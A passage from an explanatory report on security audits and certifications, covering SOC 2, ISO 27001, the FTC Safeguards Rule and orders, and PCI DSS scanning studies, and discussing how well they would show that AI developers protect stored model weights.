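European rules provide for the first three. The European Commission states that a changed threat could require a re-assessment even if the product has not changed. The certification body can then confirm, extend or withdraw the certificate, or replace it with one of different scope. It can also suspend the certificate while the maker repairs a fault. But the body has considerable discretion over whether to start a review, and it has no reason to know that a developer has moved its encryptors from a guarded building to a rented one. The developer has to track such moves itself. It also has to keep a list of the chips and libraries inside its devices so that it can tell whether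 the next vulnerability like EUCLEAK affects them.

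## SOC 2 reports on one date and over a period

Most of a certified encryptor's protection is built in at the factory, but many other controls are tasks that staff must keep doing, such as checking every quarter who can read the stored model weights. Technology companies usually answer customers' questions about such work with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. Independent accountants write these reports under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body.

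*The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an article in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, explains that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, although companies often call it one. The accountant uses the AICPA's criteria to give an opinion on a system that the company has described. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company can choose to have only some of these categories examined.

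### Type 1 and Type 2

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has put one of these reports on its website. *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, and only the security category. The auditor concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 and would meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date". In a Type 1 report, the auditor therefore gives an opinion on how the controls are designed and assumes that they operate effectively. The auditor signed this report on 16 December, four and a half months after the date it covers.

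A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, which auditors judge mainly from samples, according to the audit firm Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*. The Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results. The compliance software company Secureframe gives a typical period of three to 12 months, while Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives 12 months as typical, with a range of six to 18. For example, the software company Exa's report covered three months of 2025, and QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026) covers a full year.

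The length of the audit period matters most for controls that operate rarely. A quarterly review happens once in a three-month period, so the auditor has only one to examine, and a yearly penetration test may not fall within the period. Yet a company audited over three months and one audited over a longer period can both truthfully tell customers that they have a Type 2 report.

SOC 2 reports have no expiry date, but the AICPA's logo rules encourage companies to renew them. A company may display the SOC logo for only 12 months after the date of its report, according to terms reprinted in Automation Consultants' *A Type 2 Independent Services Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2025).

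### Testing one control over a year

Suppose a developer includes its weight store in a Type 2 audit that covers 1 July to 30 June. Under one of its controls, similar to one in METR's report, the developer reviews access every quarter and tracks any required changes until they are complete.

The auditor first defines the population, meaning every time the control should have operated. Here, that is the four reviews in September, December, March and June. The auditor also needs to know that each review started from a complete list of accounts. If the list left out a group of contractors, the manager could review every name on it and still miss people who can copy the weights.

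Next, the auditor draws a sample, say the September and March reviews. If only one of the four reviews is faulty, a random sample of two has a 50% chance of missing it. A skipped review is easier to catch, because the auditor would find only three records instead of four.

For each sampled review, the auditor inspects the dated list of accounts, the manager's decision on each account, and the records showing that engineers removed access where the manager asked them to. SuperfastCPA's *ISC CPA Exam*, a study guide for accountants, describes the basic check as confirming that quarterly reviews took place on schedule and were properly documented. A manager who approved every name without reading the list would pass that check. An auditor who also compares the list with personnel records could discover that the manager had approved the account of someone who left in January.

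Suppose the September records are in order, but in March the manager marked three accounts for removal, engineers removed only two, and nobody noticed. The auditor records this as an exception, meaning that the control did not work as described. *Examples of Circumstances That May Be Deficiencies, Significant Deficiencies, or Material Weaknesses*, general audit guidance from the North Carolina Department of State Treasurer, treats even one exception as more than negligible if the auditor designed the sample expecting none, because the sample no longer provides the intended confidence.

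The auditor may then examine the other two reviews and look for another control that limited the harm. For example, the audit firm Schellman says that when users have excessive access, a monthly or quarterly access review can help show that the company would have caught the problem. Here the access review itself failed, so the developer needs other evidence, such as a reliable process for closing accounts when people leave. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's access reviews as a backstop to such routine processes, which handle the vast majority of changes.

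Finally, the auditor decides whether to qualify the opinion, which means stating that the controls met the criteria except in a particular respect. According to CPA Exams Mastery, another study guide, the auditor weighs how much risk each exception created and can still give a clean opinion when there are minor ones. The opinion might stay clean if the forgotten account belonged to an engineer who had moved to a neighbouring team, but the auditor would have a strong reason to qualify it if the account belonged to a dismissed employee who could still copy the weights. The test results list the exception in both cases, so customers should read them as well as the opinion. Customers decide how to respond to a qualified opinion, which does not by itself force the developer to stop anything.

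Even if all four reviews were faultless, a lapse between two of them could go unnoticed, like the weekend without an egress limit. If an administrator gave a large group access in October and removed it in November, the auditor could still correctly report that the quarterly review operated effectively all year.

### What the auditor leaves out

The company's management writes the system description, lists the controls and decides which systems are in scope. METR's description covers its production platform but excludes accounts outside production and developer sandboxes, which are separate areas where staff try out code. An auditor can object if the description is misleading, but a narrow scope is acceptable if the description discloses it.

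METR's auditor also did not examine Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform and physically protects its servers. The auditor assumed that Amazon's controls work, and METR reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report once a year. With this arrangement, Amazon's customers don't each have to send an auditor to the same data centres, but METR's customers rely on two reports with different dates and scopes.

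The auditor tests the listed controls but does not try to break in. METR's commitments include regular vulnerability scans and penetration tests, and a Type 2 auditor would normally check that these took place and that the company dealt with the findings. SOC 2 also does not specify how strong an attacker the controls should stop, so a clean report does not correspond to any of RAND's Security Levels.

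Both types of report cover only the past. METR's auditor warns against projecting the conclusions into the future, since controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions".

### A clean report without the weight store

A developer could have an accurate, clean Type 2 report that provides no evidence about its weight store. Suppose it sells access to its models and describes the audited system as "the customer platform", consisting of the website, customer accounts, stored conversations and billing. The auditor samples access reviews for the conversation database and finds no exceptions. But the weights are on a research cluster outside the described system, where 400 employees can read them.

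A developer may leave model weights out of a SOC 2 report without intending to hide anything. SOC 2 criteria concern whether a company meets its service commitments, and customers mostly want to know that their own data is safe. The weights belong to the developer, so customers have less reason to ask about them. Even if the audited platform includes servers that run the model, the report may cover one copy of the weights and leave out the copies used for training or experiments.

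A reader relying on a SOC 2 report as evidence about weight security would need to check that the system description names the weight store and all its copies, that the listed controls apply to them, and that the auditor tested those controls over a recent period.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and its yearly visits

AI developers often also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for how an organisation identifies information security risks, chooses controls and checks them. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which normally last three years. They audit the whole management system at the start, carry out a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year, and conduct another full audit before renewal. If the organisation fails to correct a serious problem, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

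The yearly visits make this a form of repeated testing, but each visit covers only part of the system. Outside auditors might examine the access reviews for the weight store in the first year and not again until the renewal audit. In the earlier example, an access rule that nobody checked for three years was broken 48 percent of the time. The standard also requires the organisation to audit itself, so how long such a fault lasts depends heavily on how good those internal audits are.

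A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives customers more detail than an ISO certificate because it describes individual tests and exceptions, while the certificate mainly confirms that the management system met the standard. However, ISO certification has a clear mechanism for failure, which SOC 2 lacks. The scope of either can exclude the model weights.

### What AI developers say they hold

The table combines OpenAI's *Trust Portal* with OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), and adds a support page from Anthropic and xAI's *Security* page.

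| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO certificates | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Type 2, July 2025 to June 2026, in every category except processing integrity | 27001 and three related standards on cloud security and privacy | Products including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API platform (through which other companies' software uses the models) and the coding assistant Codex |
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2, no period given | 27001, and 42001 on managing AI systems | Commercial products, including Claude for Work and the API |
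| xAI | Type 2, no period given | None named | Not stated; customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see details |

OpenAI's previous report covered January to June 2025, so the two reports together cover 18 months without a gap. They are better evidence that the controls kept operating than one short report would be, at least for the products in scope.

None of these public descriptions mentions stored weights. The full reports may cover them, but companies usually share those only with customers under confidentiality terms. Someone who knows only that a developer is "SOC 2 compliant" cannot tell whether the report covers stored weights.

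### METR's incidents after its report

METR had two notable security incidents within ten months of the date of its Type 1 opinion. According to METR (2026), a researcher had set up a personal cloud server that could control AI agents. A flaw in its software silently disabled the login check, and in March 2026 an attacker found the server. The server held an API key, a code that lets software use a model on METR's account. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of free credits that a developer had given METR for its publicly available models. METR was used to heavy traffic from its own experiments and did not notice at first.

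METR does not say whether the server was within the scope of its SOC 2 report. It was a personal server, so it seems to fall outside the production platform that the auditor examined. If so, a Type 2 report with the same scope would probably have missed it too, however long the period.

In the second incident, around May 2026, a change to METR's public tools accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer, and a bug made unpublished data reachable. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but some sensitive model data had ended up in it. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. Attackers had probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. It believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. METR then hired its security consultants for more red-teaming.

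These incidents do not show that the auditor made a mistake, or that audits fail to reduce breaches. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without reports, or follow organisations before and after their first audit. A simple comparison could mislead in either direction, because companies that pay for audits may have larger security budgets but may also hold more valuable data and detect more of their breaches.

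### When the audit itself is in doubt

A SOC 2 report is only as reliable as the auditor's work, which came under scrutiny in 2026. Many companies use compliance platforms, software that collects evidence for auditors. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused one provider, the American startup Delve, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the accuser also claimed that Delve had produced identical audit reports.

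Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance, customer deception* quotes the company calling the whistleblower's post "misleading". Similar wording alone would not prove fraud, because many companies use the same cloud services and list nearly the same controls. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be harder to explain. IANS notes that if certifications turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

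The AICPA had broader concerns about the market. In February 2026, before IANS covered the allegations, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' warnings that vendors were lowering quality by promoting faster and cheaper reports. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* later warned that an auditor's independence is at risk if a deal with a platform restricts the auditor's access to evidence or choice of scope and timing.

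Accounting firms also undergo peer review, in which other accountants check the quality of their audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance issued in May 2026 that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes audits implausibly fast or shows other signs of risk, reviewers may select about five audits led by different partners and compare them with each other and with earlier years' reports. They look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. If the firm did not adapt its audits to each client's risks, reviewers will probably judge that the audits failed to meet professional standards, and the firm may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed audits.

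## The US Safeguards Rule, which makes regular testing a legal duty

Companies mostly commission SOC 2 reports because customers ask for them, but many US financial firms are also legally required to keep testing their security. This requirement comes from the Safeguards Rule, which has been in force since 2003 and is issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The rule covers businesses such as mortgage lenders, pawnbrokers, car dealers that arrange loans and colleges that handle student aid, but not banks, which answer to other regulators.

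The rule protects customer information held by financial firms. It does not cover model weights as such, and few AI developers are financial firms. A lender that trained its own credit-scoring model would have to protect the customer records in its training data, but the rule would not require it to protect the weights for their own sake. The rule is useful here as an example of a law that sets test intervals, and for the arguments about what those intervals should be.

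### What firms must test, and when

Paragraph (d) of *§ 314.4 Elements*, in the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR), requires a firm to "regularly test or otherwise monitor" whether its key controls work. For computer systems, the firm can use effective continuous monitoring or another system that detects, on an ongoing basis, changes that may create vulnerabilities. A firm without either must run a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment at least every six months.

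A vulnerability assessment means a vulnerability scan or a similar review. The firm must run an extra one whenever its operations or business arrangements change materially, and whenever it has reason to know of something else that may materially affect its security programme. Neither trigger requires the firm to run its yearly penetration test early.

On this schedule, a fault that a scan can find goes undetected for three months on average, and a fault that only a penetration test can find goes undetected for six. Paragraph (d) does not require an outside tester, so a firm can use its own staff. It also does not specify how strong an attacker the controls should stop. The firm decides in its risk assessment which threats are reasonably foreseeable, and those threats determine the scope of the penetration test.

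The firm must then evaluate and adjust its security programme in light of the results. The person in charge of the programme must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and the regulation suggests that the report cover test results, among other subjects. Firms do not routinely send these results to the FTC, but they must notify it within 30 days of discovering certain breaches that involve at least 500 consumers.

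Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from the fixed testing schedule, the written risk assessment, the incident response plan and the board report. They must still test or monitor their safeguards regularly. The FTC based the threshold on consumers rather than revenue or staff because a tiny firm can hold a lot of sensitive data. A similar threshold would not work for model weights, since a developer with no customers could still have weights worth stealing.

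### From a general duty to fixed intervals

The original rule required firms to test or monitor their key controls regularly and to adjust their programmes afterwards. But it set no interval, much as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires only "periodic" evaluation. The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021), the notice that amended the rule, added the schedule, the board report and the small-firm exemption. It also records that industry groups generally opposed the changes, while consumer groups, academics and security experts generally supported them.

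Many objections concerned cost. The pawnbrokers' association argued that small shops could not afford penetration tests and vulnerability assessments, and that their staff would probably notice a break-in anyway. The FTC answered that the smallest firms would be exempt and that free, automated tools exist for vulnerability assessments. Larger firms could save money by separating their networks and testing only the systems that hold customer information or connect to them. A lender that kept its model weights on a fully separate network could therefore leave that network out of the tests.

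Others objected to fixed intervals. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, wanted each institution to design its own approach, and the wireless industry group CTIA wanted less frequent tests. The FTC conceded that penetration tests of large systems can be slow and costly, but replied that longer gaps would leave weaknesses open to attack. The same is true of a six-month or two-year interval, so this does not explain why a year is right. The FTC also decided that two vulnerability assessments a year might be too few to detect new threats, so it added the event-triggered assessments, which were not in its 2019 proposal.

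The FTC described continuous monitoring as real-time, ongoing monitoring of a system's security, including threats, wrong settings and other vulnerabilities. The colleges feared that they would have to monitor every part of their decentralised networks, and another commenter found the monitoring and testing requirements "overlapping and confusing". The FTC replied that firms need only do either the monitoring or the testing. It also said that continuous monitoring is separate from the duty to monitor what users do, which is meant to detect misuse by people with access.

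Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy wanted the FTC to require both continuous monitoring and penetration testing. It argued that monitoring is very effective for off-the-shelf systems, while penetration tests are better at finding subtle problems, flaws in a firm's own software and faults in how systems interact. The FTC expected many firms to do both but thought the cost might not be justified for all of them.

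Princeton is right that the rule has a gap. A firm with effective monitoring never has to let testers attack its systems, so it may never discover a bad design.

The FTC also considered whether a certificate could replace repeated checks. The original rule required firms to assess a service provider's safeguards only when they hired it, but the amendment requires periodic assessments afterwards. HITRUST, which runs a security certification programme, suggested that a provider's certificate should be enough. The FTC agreed that a certificate could be a significant part of the assessment but declined to accept it as sufficient in every case. However, it recognised that small firms can't demand access to a large provider's systems, and said they might simply review public reports of security failures and changes to the service. These firms could learn less from the repeated check than from a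 certificate.

### A lender moves its customer database

Suppose a lender with 200,000 customers has no effective continuous monitoring. It runs a penetration test every March and a vulnerability assessment every March and September. In June, it moves its customer database from its own servers to a cloud company.

| Duty | What the lender must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change management | Follow its procedures for assessing the new system and the effect of the move | Depends on the lender's procedures |
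| Service providers | Choose a capable cloud company, require safeguards by contract and reassess them periodically | No fixed interval for reassessment |
| Vulnerability assessment | Run an extra assessment, because the move is a material change | No number of days |
| Programme review | Adjust the security programme in light of the move and the test results | No number of days |
| Board report | Include the move if it is material to security | At least yearly |
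| Penetration test | Nothing extra | The next yearly test |

Car dealers had argued that firms whose systems had not changed "for some time" should not need change management procedures. The FTC replied that few systems stay unchanged for long. The lender's procedures could therefore prevent some faults from arising in June, whereas a later test could only detect them afterward.

Suppose an engineer gives all 300 employees access to the database so work can continue during the move, and never removes it. The extra vulnerability assessment in June may miss this, because an overly broad permission is not a publicly known flaw. The lender must also review access periodically and monitor users' activity. Either could reveal the mistake, but the regulation doesn't set an interval for the access review. If both miss it, the next good chance to find it is the penetration test in March, nine months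 after the move, provided the test covers the new database.

The wait could be longer, because the regulation requires "annual" penetration testing but does not explicitly limit the gap between tests to 12 months. If one test per calendar year is enough, the lender could postpone the next one until December of the following year, 18 months after the move. The regulation also sets no deadline for fixing the weaknesses a test finds.

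With good continuous monitoring, the lender could learn about the new permission the same day, if the system tracks permissions and somebody acts on the alert. But the lender initially decides for itself whether its monitoring is "effective", because the regulation includes no procedure for approving a system in advance.

New York's financial regulator has closed some of these gaps for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. Section 500.5 of its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, originally offered a similar choice between continuous monitoring and periodic tests. Since the 2023 amendments, firms above a size threshold must run a penetration test from both inside and outside their systems at least once a year, even if they monitor continuously. They must also run automated vulnerability scans, manually review systems that the scans do not cover, repeat the scans promptly after material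 system changes, and fix vulnerabilities in good time, starting with the most dangerous. But each firm sets its scanning frequency from its own risk assessment, so the New York rule lacks the FTC's six-month limit. The lender in the example would still wait until March for its next penetration test.

### Outside assessments under FTC orders

The FTC can impose stricter checks on a company after a security failure, and its settlement orders often require outside assessments for many years. These orders rest on the FTC's general consumer protection powers, so they can also cover companies outside finance.

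In a recent example, the FTC alleged that a vendor warned Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, about numerous vulnerabilities on its network in January 2020, and that Illuminate did not adequately correct them. Almost two years after the warning, according to the FTC, a hacker gained access to the personal data of 10.1 million students. Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the allegations. If they are accurate, Illuminate knew about the weaknesses in time to fix them, and more frequent testing would have achieved little without repairs.

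The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 5 June 2026 requires Illuminate to scan its networks every four months and run a penetration test every year. It must also do both within 120 days of a breach that it has to report to a government body. An outside assessor must examine the whole security programme, with the first assessment covering at least 180 days and each later one covering two years. These assessments continue for ten years, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders* notes that FTC orders have usually lasted 20.

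Each assessment covers a whole period, like a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, but is too slow to be the main way to detect faults. The assessor has 60 days after each two-year period to finish, so a failure on the first day might not be reported for 26 months. Illuminate must send the first assessment to the FTC but only has to provide later ones on request. Between assessments, Illuminate attests to its own compliance through a yearly certification by its chief information security officer.

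The order is stricter than the Safeguards Rule about routine scans but less strict about scans after a change. If Illuminate moved a student database, it would have to re-evaluate its programme, but the move alone would not require a new scan, and the next one could be almost four months away.

In 2018, a federal appeals court struck down an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD for being too vague to enforce. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the agency responded by making its orders more specific and holding assessors more accountable. The FTC also sometimes objects to the assessments. In 2023, its staff told Scott Zuckerman, who had run the phone-monitoring company SpyFone, that he was violating his order because of a problem with the initial assessment of his businesses.

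### Facebook's clean assessment

In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had, among other things, let outside apps take more personal data than they needed. The resulting order required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do them.

A psychology professor later built a quiz app on Facebook. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018), the app collected data from nearly 300,000 people who used it and from their Facebook friends. The professor then broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. This affected as many as 87 million users.

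PwC's *Independent Assessor’s Report on Facebook’s Privacy Program* (2018) covers 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 and concludes that the privacy controls worked with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. The report was released publicly in 2018, but 9to5Mac dates it to 12 April 2017. The app had collected the data earlier, in the two years covered by PwC's preceding report. But Facebook executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, according to CBS News's report of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's testimony. That was about 16 months before PwC signed its report.

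PwC's scope explains part of the result. It examined an assertion by Facebook's management, measured against criteria specific to the company. In the 2017 report, PwC also explains that it examined evidence on a test basis, meaning that it did not check everything, and left out affiliates that operated independently. It did not assess whether Facebook complied with privacy laws. The exclusion of affiliates probably made no difference here, because the quiz app ran on Facebook's main service. (Facebook had defended its treatment of acquired companies in a letter that the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained, arguing that even those operating independently benefited from controls that PwC tested.)

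The choice of criteria matters more. Facebook allowed the app to collect data from users' friends, and the professor broke the rules only when he passed the data on. A control on apps' access could therefore have worked as Facebook designed it and still exposed millions of people's data. If PwC mainly checked whether controls operated as Facebook described them, monthly assessments against the same criteria would probably have reached the same conclusion.

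That does not explain why the second assessment was still clean after executives had learned of the misuse. An assessor who knew about it would have had strong reason to examine how Facebook supervised apps. The Los Angeles Times could not determine whether Facebook had told PwC, and more than half of the report's 54 pages were fully redacted. Readers therefore cannot tell whether PwC lacked the information, considered the issue outside the assessment's scope, or knew and still judged the controls effective overall.

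PwC's next assessment was much less favourable. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC could not complete the work but would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough. By then, the affair was public and the FTC was investigating. The controls may have worsened, or PwC may have applied a stricter test or received better information.

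Critics also pointed to the relationship between the company and its assessor. The Daily Herald reports that Facebook chose PwC itself, although the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process. It quotes William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, who said the country had been trying to do such oversight "on the cheap". Facebook's later agreement with the FTC kept the requirement for an FTC-approved assessor. Protti (2021) writes in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the first report under this agreement went to the FTC, the Department of Justice and a committee of Facebook's board.

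The Illuminate order addresses several of these weaknesses. It lists many of the required safeguards, so the company cannot choose all the criteria. Illuminate must disclose all material facts to its assessor. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on management's assertions and must explain why the evidence is sufficient. The assessor must also identify gaps, follow up on earlier ones and state how many hours each team member worked. As in Facebook's case, the company still chooses and hires the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval.

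## Payment cards, where required scans missed known weaknesses

PwC judged Facebook's privacy programme against criteria specific to the company. A shop that takes card payments has much less influence over how it is tested, because the card industry sets the tests and the pass mark and keeps a list of approved testers. The rules are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, now in version 4.0.1. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed the Council to maintain common rules for everyone who handles card data.

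### What merchants must test, and when

PCI DSS protects card numbers and related data, such as PINs, wherever an organisation stores, processes or transmits them. Regular testing is one of its 12 main requirements. The table combines the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* with Blaze Infosec's *PCI penetration testing* and Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies*.

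| Check | Longest interval | Also after a significant change? |
|---|---|---|
| External vulnerability scan of internet-facing systems | Three months | Yes |
| Internal vulnerability scan | Three months | Yes |
| Penetration test, from inside and outside | 12 months | Yes |
| Test of the barriers that separate card systems from the rest of the network | 12 months for merchants, six for their service providers | Yes, if the barriers change |
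| Confirmation of which systems the standard covers | 12 months | Yes |

Only an approved scanning vendor, a company on the Council's list, may run the quarterly external scan. Any qualified person who is organisationally independent of the tested systems can run the extra external scan after a significant change, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 11.3.2.1*. Qualified staff can do the internal scans and the penetration test. The standard requires no particular certificate for penetration testers, according to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*.

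A merchant passes the external scan if the vendor finds no flaw scoring 4.0 or more out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale, and nothing that causes an automatic failure, such as a default password. Otherwise the merchant must fix the problem and order another scan. A merchant that cannot show four passing scans for the past year, because it scheduled them badly or left flaws unfixed, has not met the requirement. The pass mark is based on the severity of each flaw and doesn't measure how strong an attacker the merchant could resist.

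The Council doesn't enforce any of this. Card brands and acquirers (the banks that process merchants' card payments) decide who must prove compliance and how. A merchant needs to satisfy its acquirer to keep its account, and a card brand may fine the merchant if non-compliance leads to a breach. Software Secured's *PCI DSS Pentesting Guide* sets out Visa's widely used thresholds, under which merchants with more than six million transactions a year need a yearly on-site assessment by an outside assessor. Most smaller merchants rely on scans and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

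### A shop with 35 planted flaws

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested the scanning vendors. They built BuggyCart, a working online shop based on the free software OpenCart, and planted 35 flaws in it. An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of them. The other six concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers in the shop's database, which an outside scan cannot access. To pass, merchants have to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws.

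The researchers ordered scans as ordinary customers from four vendors approved by the Council and two that sell card-industry scans without its approval. Each vendor first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what the vendor demanded and had the shop scanned again, repeating this until the vendor certified the shop. They used a dummy payment system and took the shop offline after each scan, so they put no real customers at risk.

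| Vendor | Approved? | List price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Found but allowed to remain | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 7 | 20 |

Vendor 4 uses vendor 1's scanning system, so the two have identical results.

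All six vendors certified a shop that they should have failed. Even vendor 2, the strictest, certified it with seven flaws that merchants must fix. One flaw, which none of the six vendors detected, was that the shop sent sensitive information, such as login details, over an unencrypted connection. Two others allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker could run database commands by typing them into the customer and administrator login pages. The vendors seem to have looked for such flaws, since each scan sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests.

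Some of these flaws are hard to detect from outside. The researchers also tried four general website scanners on seven flaws that the card-industry scanners had missed. The two commercial ones found none, and the two free ones, w3af and ZAP, found one each.

Technical difficulty explains only some of the results. Every vendor noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which should cause an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines. Only vendors 2 and 5 made the researchers fix it. The others classed it as low-risk or informational and issued the certificate. According to Rahaman and colleagues, five of the six vendors broke the guidelines by passing the shop despite flaws their own scans had detected.

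Six vendors are too few to represent the industry, which had 97 approved vendors in April 2019. The researchers also warn against concluding that unapproved vendors do worse, although one of them had the weakest result.

### Live shopping sites

The researchers then built a gentler scanner that could check for 17 of the flaws without disturbing a live site. In May 2019 they ran it on 1,203 websites that accept card payments. They found at least one flaw on 1,135 sites (94 percent) and at least one that the owner should have had to fix on 1,031 (86 percent). On 520 sites (43 percent) they found two or more of these must-fix flaws. A manual check of 100 sites turned up only one false alarm, so false alarms explain little of this.

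The flaws behind the 86 percent figure vary widely in seriousness. The most common must-fix flaw, found on 63 percent of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. This harms customers only if an attacker supplies a malicious script. More directly dangerous flaws were less common. About 14 percent of sites allowed unencrypted connections for sensitive information, 9 percent ran a vulnerable version of remote-login software, and 5 percent exposed their database to the internet.

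The survey is also weaker evidence about vendors than the BuggyCart experiment. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require proof of compliance, but they could not confirm this for each site. Some sites may not have needed a scan. Merchants that qualified for the shortest questionnaire, SAQ A, had no scanning requirement until version 4 of the standard, according to SecurityMetrics' *Updates to Vulnerability Scanning Requirements for PCI Requirement 11*. These merchants include online shops that leave payment to another company.

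### What the Council has changed since

That exemption has narrowed. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors* says that online shops need approved scans if they send customers to another company's payment page or embed its payment form. Merchants must also inventory, authorise and monitor the scripts on their payment pages, which addresses the most common must-fix flaw in the survey. Organisations had until 31 March 2025 to comply fully with version 4. Version 4.0.1 only corrected and clarified the text, and in June 2026 the Council asked for comments on it as a first step towards the next version.

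A member of the Council told the researchers in 2019 that the Council had passed their paper to the companies that run the test sites it uses to approve vendors. The Council keeps changing those sites so that vendors cannot learn the answers, and it routinely warns or removes vendors after customers complain. These measures are sensible, but extending scans to more shops does not make a scanner better at recognising SQL injection, and somebody would have to repeat the BuggyCart experiment to find out whether vendors have improved.

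### Who pays the tester

A merchant chooses and pays its own scanning vendor, and it needs a passing result. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a lenient vendor might therefore earn more than a strict one, because merchants that keep failing may switch vendors.

The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. A vendor that detects an exposed database and still certifies the shop could have failed it but chose not to. The missed SQL injection flaws may instead reflect technical limits, because scanners that issue no certificates mostly missed them too. Price was a poor guide to strictness. The most expensive vendor allowed seven of the flaws it had found to remain, while the cheapest approved vendor allowed three.

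Strict testing also created unnecessary work in the experiment. Vendor 2 wrongly reported a SQL injection flaw in the shop's currency switcher, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate. A real merchant might well have switched to a vendor that reported fewer problems, and could not easily have known whether the new vendor was raising fewer false alarms or missing real flaws.

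The Council is in a good position to counter this pressure because it approves all the vendors and can remove them. However, a vendor could perform well on the Council's test sites and then scan paying customers less strictly. Vendors would find it harder to prepare for secret test purchases like the researchers'. Acquirers are supposed to provide another check by reading merchants' reports, but Rahaman and colleagues doubt that anyone reviews millions of scans and questionnaires well by hand every quarter. The questionnaires are also hard to verify. A scanner could automatically check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest one.

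As with EUCLEAK, repeating the same test more often would not help if the scanner cannot recognise a flaw or its owner lets the flaw pass. The buyer needs to know how good the test is, and BuggyCart shows a practical way to find out. An AI developer could build a replica of its weight store without the real weights, plant a dozen known faults in it, and count how many its testers report. The count would not show how well they find faults that nobody has thought of, but testers who miss most of the planted faults are unlikely to do better on those.

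### Lapses between assessments

Merchants can also fall out of compliance after an accurate assessment. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security assessments, uses interim assessments in its *2024 Payment Security Report*. These take place several months before the final yearly assessment. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, and the table shows the share that still met every requirement at the interim one.

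| Year | Fully compliant at interim assessment |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

The latest figures come from a small sample supplied by Verizon and five other assessment firms. The published percentages imply about 65 reports in 2023 and 35 in 2022. Nine compliant organisations out of 63 would give the 14.3 percent for 2023. Even if the sample were random, the true share of compliant organisations could plausibly be from 7 to 25 percent. It was not random, and Verizon does not claim that it represents all organisations. Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4 of the standard took attention away from the old version.

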